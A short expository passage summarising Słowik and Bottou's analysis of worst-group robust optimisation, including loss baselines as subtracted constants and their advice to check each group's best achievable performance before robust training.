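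Słowik and Bottou treat the baselines as one case of a more general adjustment, in which the designer subtracts a constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum. They prove that any local minimum of a weighted average of the group losses is also a local minimum of the adjusted worst-case objective for some choice of constants. The worst-case form therefore rules out very little by itself, and the designer decides which outcomes are acceptable by choosing the constants.

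They advise finding the best achievable performance for each group separately, and checking whether it is good enough, before doing any robust training. If it is not, the designer should first find out why, and collect more data or change the model. This answers the worry about excusing a badly served group, provided that somebody makes the check. The check is feasible for a handful of groups, but not for perturbed images, because the set of possible changes is infinite and nobody can train a separate best model for each one.
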